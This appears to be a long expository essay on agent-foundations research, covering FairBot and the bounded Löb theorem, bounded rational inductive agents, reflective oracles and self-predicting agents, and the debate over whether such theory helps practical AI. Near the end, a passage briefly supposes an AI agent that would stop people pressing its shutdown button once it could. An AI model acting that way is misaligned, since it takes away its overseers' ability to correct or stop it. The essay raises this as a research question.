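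2. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. But that is what ψ(k) says, so the theory has now proved ψ(k) for all large k with one general argument.
3. To prove ψ(k) for a particular k, copy out the general argument and put in the number. The argument has a fixed length, and writing the number takes about as many characters as it has digits. For large k, the total is below g(k).
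4. So ψ(k) has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

A limit of a trillion characters can be written in only 13 digits, so a proof that refers to FairBot's own search without running it can fit easily within the limit. A simulation of the search, however, would never end.

The result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Suppose each of two programs cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and allows somewhat longer proofs for opponents with longer code. If their limits on proof length are large enough, they cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles. If each program instead cooperates with probability 0.95 once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

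The same reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of it defect against each other. A proof of defection would make defection true, so the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists.

Critch got his question from the unlimited agents, along with a reason to expect a surprising answer. His proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof length in characters. He writes that Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for it. Logicians already had Löb's theorem and work on proof lengths, so somebody could have found the bounded theorem without the earlier agents. It is less clear that anyone would have looked for it, since many experts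 expected the FairBots to defect.

Writing a working program was still an open problem in 2022. The version that Critch and colleagues analyse looks for a proof by trying strings in alphabetical order, and with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. They conjecture that a program with a better search could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer, and propose writing one in HOL or Coq, two systems for checking proofs by machine. A search that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, so the practical question is how different the two programs could be before the search became too slow.

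### Agents that hold hypotheses to their promises

Garrabrant showed in 2017 that an agent can choose badly if it takes its probabilities from a logical inductor and maximizes expected payoff. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) cites that failure and takes a different approach. Its agent learns which advice to follow without assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

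Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
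2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and in the rounds where the agent rejects it, the running total of rewards minus promises on those tests must fall without limit.

One of their examples uses the contrary program D again. An agent can take a₀, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or a₁, which gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both rewards would also know which option it was going to choose, and would then see that the other option was better and choose that instead. So no deterministic agent can know both rewards and always take the better option.

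A bounded rational inductive agent avoids this problem. One hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2. Taking a₀ gives exactly that reward, so the hypothesis's total never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is at least 1/2. The agent does not overestimate, so its average reward is also at least 1/2 in the long run. Taking a₁ always gives a reward of 0, so the agent must take a₀ nearly every time.

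Oesterheld and colleagues dropped the requirement that the agent do nearly as well as it would have done with the other option. That requirement credits a₁ with a reward of 1 in every round in which the agent took a₀, even though the agent could never have received it, because a₁ gives that reward only when the agent doesn't take it. The new criterion depends only on rewards the agent actually receives.

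To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4, and soon it can't afford to bid so much. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that the agent never permanently stops testing it. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) in round n. For the first hypothesis, this adds up to about 14 over a million rounds, enough to cover about 36 losses of 0.4, but the total grows without limit. The allowances paid out in each round shrink towards zero, and so does the agent's average overestimation.

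This agent needs far less computation than the known logical inductor. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time, the agent needs only slightly more, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It needs this extra time because a hypothesis could otherwise calculate the agent's choice and recommend a different one, with an estimate slightly above the agent's own. The agent would never follow that hypothesis's recommendations, so it would never have grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. As with the predictor of programs that stop within n² steps, a small advantage in computing power makes the requirements consistent.

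When two such agents play a game, the criterion allows many different outcomes. A player's secure payoff is the reward it can guarantee with a fixed action, whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their secure payoffs, there are two agents that meet the criterion and settle arbitrarily close to that pattern. In the long run, neither agent ever averages less than its secure payoff. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, divided by 3 to fit the scale, the secure payoff is 1/3 and mutual cooperation pays 2/3, so the agents can learn to cooperate. They don't cooperate for the sake of future rounds, since each tries only to maximize its present reward. Cooperation can last if, for example, the two agents tend to test defection at the same time. Defecting then earns only 1/3, so a hypothesis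 that it earns 1 loses credibility.

Logical induction contributed the idea of judging a reasoner against every efficient rival, and Garrabrant's failed combination showed what to avoid. Oesterheld and colleagues say that his work with others on logical induction partly inspired theirs, and Demski has worked on both subjects. But research on bandit problems, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best, also compares learners with a panel of experts, so it could have led to a similar theory. The new criterion does not yet imply anything like a logical inductor's coherence. The paper's closing questions include whether the criterion can help people build better real systems.

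An older approach, in Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), starts from the computational limits and looks for the best program that a given machine can run. They believed, but had not proved, that simple designs that would be rational given enough computing time may be poor starting points for this search. Oesterheld and colleagues reply in effect that boundedly optimal programs are generally hard to design, while their own approach comes with a general construction, though the resulting agents behave sensibly only in the long run.

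### An oracle inside the market

People have also tried to rebuild logical induction from a bounded reflective oracle, which answers questions only about programs with limited running time. The two constructions are compatible because both depend on fixed points. The original logical inductor has to search for its prices, but an oracle can supply a suitable price directly.

Suppose that traders together want to buy 0.4 − x shares of a sentence at price x, where a negative number means selling. Let the price x also be the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether a machine M returns 1 more than half the time. M queries the oracle with this same question, then returns 1 with probability 0.2 if the answer is 1 and with probability 0.7 if the answer is 0. M therefore returns 1 with probability 0.7 − x/2, which is above one half exactly when the traders want to buy. If x were below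 0.4, the oracle would always answer 1, which would make x equal to 1. If x were above 0.4, the oracle would always answer 0, which would make x equal to 0. So x must be 0.4, and at that price the traders' orders cancel out.

This shows where the difficult calculation occurs but doesn't remove it, because something still has to provide the oracle. For a finite list of questions, a program can find an oracle by solving a game, as the 2015 paper showed, but nobody knows a fast way to solve such games in general. The attempt combines the two existence proofs, so it could not have been made without them, and it remains theoretical.

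### Agents that predict themselves

The most recent use of reflective oracles comes largely from outside the group that invented them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, starts from a practical problem. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, usually assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules. This assumption fails when other agents in the environment are also learning. Some newer methods account for how other agents learn, but often assume that those agents don't do the same in return.

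The agents in this paper predict their own actions as well as their observations. Their hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agent, so an agent's action can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before, against an agent very like itself, and thinks they will make the same choice with probability r. Its expected payoff is 2r if it cooperates and r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r if it defects, so cooperating is better when r is above 3/4. The reflective-oracle agents of 2015 defect even against exact copies, because they consider only what their actions cause.

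Much of the theory simply assumes that the agent has a grain of truth, meaning here that its hypotheses include the true universe. Meulemans et al. prove that, under this assumption, the agents approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

To show that the assumption can hold for a wide range of universes, the authors need an actual agent. They begin with a prior like Solomonoff's, which would normally leave out the universe the agent lives in. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses can include universes that contain the agent and others like it. They prove that these agents have a grain of truth and can predict one another consistently. The prior also gives the agents a reason to expect others like themselves, since it favours short descriptions, and a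 universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

In their introduction, they describe building on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, which other researchers published in 2023, and on papers that used reflective oracles to let AIXI consider worlds containing other AIXIs. They call the oracle a "landmark mathematical construction". Wyeth and colleagues had already connected these two lines of work. The 2023 paper assumed that its self-predicting agent belonged to the set of strategies it considered, but gave no example of such a set, and reflective oracles provide one.

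The uptake is not entirely independent evidence, because Hutter is an author of both papers. Still, it shows that researchers working on a machine learning problem found a use for a ten-year-old existence proof. The equilibrium results would hold without the oracle, since they assume a grain of truth. But without the oracle or some equivalent, there would have been no universal agent to show that the assumption is consistent. Nobody can run that agent exactly. The paper does discuss what the theory implies for current AI systems, which also predict actions and observations together, but those systems were developed earlier and independently of it.

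| Result | What the earlier work contributed | Plausible without it? | Was anything run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth: Leike and colleagues, Wyeth and colleagues | The set of strategies, the condition to relax and a step in a proof | Doubtful, though another route may exist | No |
| Bounded Löb's theorem: Critch | The question and the outline of the proof | Yes, if someone had thought to look | Still an open problem in 2022 |
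| Bounded rational inductive agents: Oesterheld and colleagues | The comparison with efficient rivals, and a failure to avoid | Yes, from research on bandit problems | Practical use left as an open question |
| Logical induction from a bounded reflective oracle | Both of the constructions it joins | No | No, only a construction on paper |
| Embedded universal agents: Meulemans and colleagues | A universal agent with a grain of truth | The equilibrium results, yes; the universal agent, doubtful | No, the universal agent is uncomputable |

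## Whether builders of practical systems need the proof

None of these results has yet given engineers a program to use, and some people who fund or build AI systems doubt that engineers need such results. The fullest public record of these doubts dates from 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked four technical advisers and eight outside experts to assess MIRI's recent work, then published most of what they wrote about three papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The three were *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on forecasting with unbounded delays, and a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about software that checks proofs about later versions of itself.

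Logical induction was not among the three, and MIRI had not yet written it up. Only Christiano, who was one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk for the grant-maker, reviewed a presentation of it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and compared the total research output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other work it might fund. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

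At least one expert thought better of logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation wrote "a very positive review" of it. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a much more robust case that the research might prove extremely valuable. When it added $2.65 million in 2019, it saw the pros and cons much as before.

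In 2017 Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, assessed the whole attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, of which existence proofs are one part. He thought a mature theory of this kind had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work, and about a 10% chance given the other work he expected. One reason was that he could not find a case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker argument than MIRI's. Soares answered that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combines ideas the field already used, such as tree search. He thought Bayesian probability was a better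 example of useful theory.

### Rules of thumb

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. One adviser expected AI systems to rely mostly on heuristics and to use logic only where it helps, so this limit would hardly affect them because they could act without waiting for a proof. Soares replied that diagonal arguments apply to heuristics too.

He is right about prediction. A neural network trained to guess the output of programs has no axioms and proves nothing, but it still gets its own version of the contrary program D wrong. An engineer may reasonably not care, because one wrong answer about a contrived program does no harm until somebody exploits it.

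The reply works less well for an agent that has to trust a successor. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on rules about provability that a neural network does not follow, so the theorem does not stop a network from being 99% confident in its successor's conclusions and acting on them. That confidence may be misplaced, but engineers would have to find that out by studying the successor, not from a proof that some ideal agent can trust its successors.

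Soares also argues that any sufficiently advanced AI will be under pressure to correct irrational habits in its own reasoning, so a safety measure that depends on such a habit may not last. This gives designers of heuristic systems some reason to ask what standard the corrections lead toward, and whether any system can meet it. But nobody has shown that a self-correcting system would end up meeting the logical induction criterion or any other formal set of requirements.

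### People as a rival demonstration

Another adviser thought that self-reference would not cause problems for a probabilistic reasoner that judged its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. This objection can extend to most of the requirements in this field. People reason about themselves, about rivals who reason about them, and about unproved mathematics, all with brains of limited speed and memory. Bounded systems can evidently do these things, so a theorem about an uncomputable oracle seems to add nothing.

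The reviews offer some support for this. Soares had predicted that a few readers of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper would call its aim impossible "because something something Gödel", but its one outside reviewer did not. The reviewer explained that Gödel's theorems stop very general logical systems from proving their own consistency, but not from checking proofs in a slightly different logic. Fallenstein and Kumar do this in layers. Software that has to survive n rounds of updates starts with the assumption that n sets of a certain enormous size exist, and each update uses up one of them. The reviewer called the need for such layers "folklore" among specialists, and credited the paper with the first working machinery for them in a general-purpose logic. Nobody had yet tried it on a program that actually updates itself.

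How well people demonstrate that a requirement can be met depends on the requirement. Anyone can see that a distant digit of pi has about a 10% chance of being a 7, so people show that a bounded reasoner can use frequencies. They do worse on coherence, and psychologists have known since the 1980s that people often rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Nobody knows their own degrees of belief to within 0.00001, and Christiano's reflection principle requires even greater precision. People also choose successors in families and firms, but without a guarantee, and they sometimes regret their choice.

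People neither meet nor fail the logical induction criterion, because it applies to an infinite sequence of prices, and changing finitely many of them doesn't affect whether the sequence meets it. A lifetime of beliefs, however unreasonable, could therefore be the start of a sequence that does.

An engineer will usually learn more from the human example than from the existence proof, because people show that a physical system can do roughly the right thing in a reasonable time. The proof shows that a program can do exactly what the definition requires, but with no useful limit on how long it takes.

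Dewey was about 75% confident that other safety research was more promising than MIRI's, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He quoted Christiano's argument that such a system needs only a vague idea of what people want, because it would have to misunderstand them badly to think they would approve of killing the user. Christiano argued that if the system starts out roughly right, it will ask questions and avoid manipulating people, and so improve. But Dewey admitted that a theory of logical uncertainty might be necessary for reliability. The system would also have no human examples to learn from for the most ambitious requirements, since no person has ever had to approve a successor far more intelligent than any human.

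### Guarantees about the limit

An adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* credited it with showing that its definition was "theoretically possible" to satisfy, but doubted that this would help with real systems. The definition describes what a system will do eventually, so a system could meet it and still claim certainty about something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system, which thinks for a while and then acts, is behaving reasonably.

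The adviser's example of better research was about Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. To update an estimate, it adds the reward it has just received to the highest estimate in the next situation. This makes the estimates systematically too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0.

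Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience, and uses one set to choose the action and the other to value it. The errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so in this example the average is 0. The adviser noted that the correction had improved the performance of modern deep learning systems.

The case is even stronger than the adviser made it, because Q-learning also has a guarantee about the limit. In a small enough problem, the program's estimates converge on the right values if it keeps trying every action and adjusts them gradually enough. But the estimates can still be too high whenever somebody stops the program and uses them.

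An outside reviewer raised the related problem that someone who has to act after n steps needs to know how far the current probability is from its final value. The reviewer suspected that no algorithm could determine this, and was right, for much the same reason that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor takes to become accurate.

The same reviewer pointed out that the method in *Inductive Coherence* has a doubly exponential running time. If it took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, it would need about 10³⁰⁸ steps for n = 10. Soares wrote that in this context "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which is progress because earlier ideal methods were not computable. He agreed that research like the work on double Q-learning was worthwhile, but thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it, so MIRI would add more elsewhere. In his view, the real disagreement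 was about whether dedicated research could change AI as much as the shift from expert systems to deep learning had, and whether AI needed such a change.

This is a reason for MIRI to choose different problems, but it doesn't answer the objection about fixed systems. A guarantee about the limit rules out only failures that no amount of further computing would fix, so someone deciding whether to use a particular system on a particular day needs a different guarantee.

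The adviser also thought that stronger results than those in *Inductive Coherence* would follow easily from studying a real system, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which estimates its chance of winning from each position. If AlphaGo has a winning strategy from one position, it should recognize that it also has one from any position where it can move to the first, which is a kind of coherence. With an unlimited search, its estimates would be perfect. But Go is easier than mathematics here, because a finite search can settle every Go position while no search can settle every mathematical statement.

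### Language without a theory of language

Trained language models hold conversations well, though nobody has written down a full set of rules for doing so. This looks like a clear counterexample to Soares's claim that people who lack a solution in principle are probably not ready to design a practical one.

But in a 2015 piece for MIRI, Soares had already included language among the problems that brute force could solve. He imagined a version of his indestructible box with questions about a conversation instead of pictures, which a bounded AIXI would also learn to answer. He described deep learning as a powerful tool for this kind of problem, which people could solve in principle but not yet in practice. The basic training of a language model resembles the box, since it scores the model's prediction of each next word.

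This saves the argument but makes its test much easier to pass. By the same reasoning, brute force can solve any task whose results can be scored reliably, including tasks that nobody understands. Shannon's chess search gave later programmers a tree of moves and a way of working back through it. A search through every program up to some length contains no ideas about grammar or meaning, so it was much less useful to the people who built language models.

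Soares does give one example of builders who valued a solution in principle. He reports that DeepMind's founders named Shane Legg's doctoral thesis as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI. Legg and Hutter had described how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force. However, Legg was one of those founders, so this is not an outsider's judgement.

Soares also concedes that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory. He thinks they would have lacked the tools to see where a method will fail, for example because its prior assigns zero probability to some possibility. He illustrates this with an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which an evolutionary search designed an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs worked by using the tracks on the circuit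 board as a radio receiver and amplifying a signal from a nearby computer, so it would have failed anywhere without such a computer.

Training works best when trainers can score what they care about. They can score whether an agent shuts down when someone presses a button in a test, but it is much harder to score whether the agent would still let people press the button once it could stop them. The success of language models is therefore weak evidence that training alone will meet the requirements for a shutdown button.

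### The search for a bridge

In August 2025, the lack of practical results led to an argument on the forum LessWrong. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) described his research as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because he studies agents, which are a real phenomenon, almost entirely by mathematical methods. He found it hard to imagine experiments that would help. A reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which is about conditions that nobody can create in a laboratory. He said that the field's persistent failure to connect idealized models to real systems made him doubt that the models were relevant. An anonymous critic replied that experiments are possible, because people and language models both behave somewhat like agents. The critic asked why anyone would expect a theory of agents to apply to a future AI if it has no consequences for either.

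Alex_Altair answered that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years he doesn't yet have one to test. Another reader, aysja, listed ideas that came from reasoning rather than experiments, including Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines. The critic replied that scientists then tested such ideas rigorously, and that people seldom hear about the elegant mathematics that never became useful.

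Turing's case doesn't fit either side well. Alex_Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled that Turing was trying to answer Hilbert's purely mathematical question of whether a mechanical method could decide which statements of logic are provable. Turing proved that no such method exists, and the machines he defined for that proof turned out to be useful.

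Cole Wyeth, who used reflective oracles in his work with Hutter and others on the grain of truth problem, replied to Showell with a possible link between the theory and practical systems. He had predicted that language models would be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without extra training, and apparently they are. He added that Peter Bloem had apparently shown that training a model on Solomonoff-like data first makes it better at predicting text, though Wyeth had not yet looked into this work. He called the connection to theory very loose.

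*LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* describes a one-week project in which larger models had a slight advantage on long sequences. This gives some support to the idea that they approximate Solomonoff induction, but according to the write-up, it is still unclear whether they do this or something else that happens to work reasonably well.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for the stronger claim and derives a practical method from it. People often include a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. The paper uses results about how Solomonoff's predictions converge to argue for choosing examples where the model has little confidence in the right answer, and its experiments support the method. But people might also have reached this method without the theory, just as a teacher might concentrate on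 the questions that a student gets wrong.

Solomonoff induction fails some of the requirements that reflective oracles and logical inductors were designed to meet. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* describes the approach as an attempt to meet two computability desiderata for a universal predictor. Sterkenburg generalizes a diagonal argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that the attempt fails. The argument is much like the proof that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable.

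If language models approximate Solomonoff induction, people have built a successful approximation to an ideal that fails its own requirements. At least for predicting text, this counts against Soares's claim that such approximations probably won't work well. It isn't evidence about how the models would perform against opponents who can predict them, where the claim was more convincing.

### Coherence as a target for training

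The probabilities language models state are a more natural place to apply logical induction, but testing them for coherence requires only classical probability theory. For any claims A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B should equal the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". Suppose a model answers 60% for A, 50% for B, 30% for "A and B" and 70% for "A or B". The separate claims add up to 110% and the combined ones to 100%, so a trader who sold tickets on the separate claims and bought them on the combined ones at these prices would make a sure profit.

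Raising "A or B" to 80% would remove the inconsistency, and so would lowering A to 50%. Coherence alone doesn't determine which repair is right, but trainers can check how often claims of each kind come true. Such a gap is a reason to improve training, but finding or reducing it doesn't require a theorem about ideal reasoners. The gap may not be dangerous either. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* argued that a system that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of its answers.

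Trainers cannot insist on complete coherence, though. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to each of a thousand claims built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". These answers are coherent only if all the claims can be true together, and nobody knows a fast general method for checking that. Trainers therefore need a weaker requirement. The proof that logical inductors exist shows that one such requirement is compatible with learning from frequencies. But trainers could penalize inconsistencies without knowing this, and the penalty might make inconsistencies rarer even if no model could avoid them all.

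A proof that a requirement can or cannot be met is more useful when an error persists and trainers have to decide whether to keep trying. The question "Will you answer no to this question?" makes either answer wrong, as the contrary program D does, so training can't get a correct "yes" or "no" from a model. Trainers who know this can ask the model for a probability instead.
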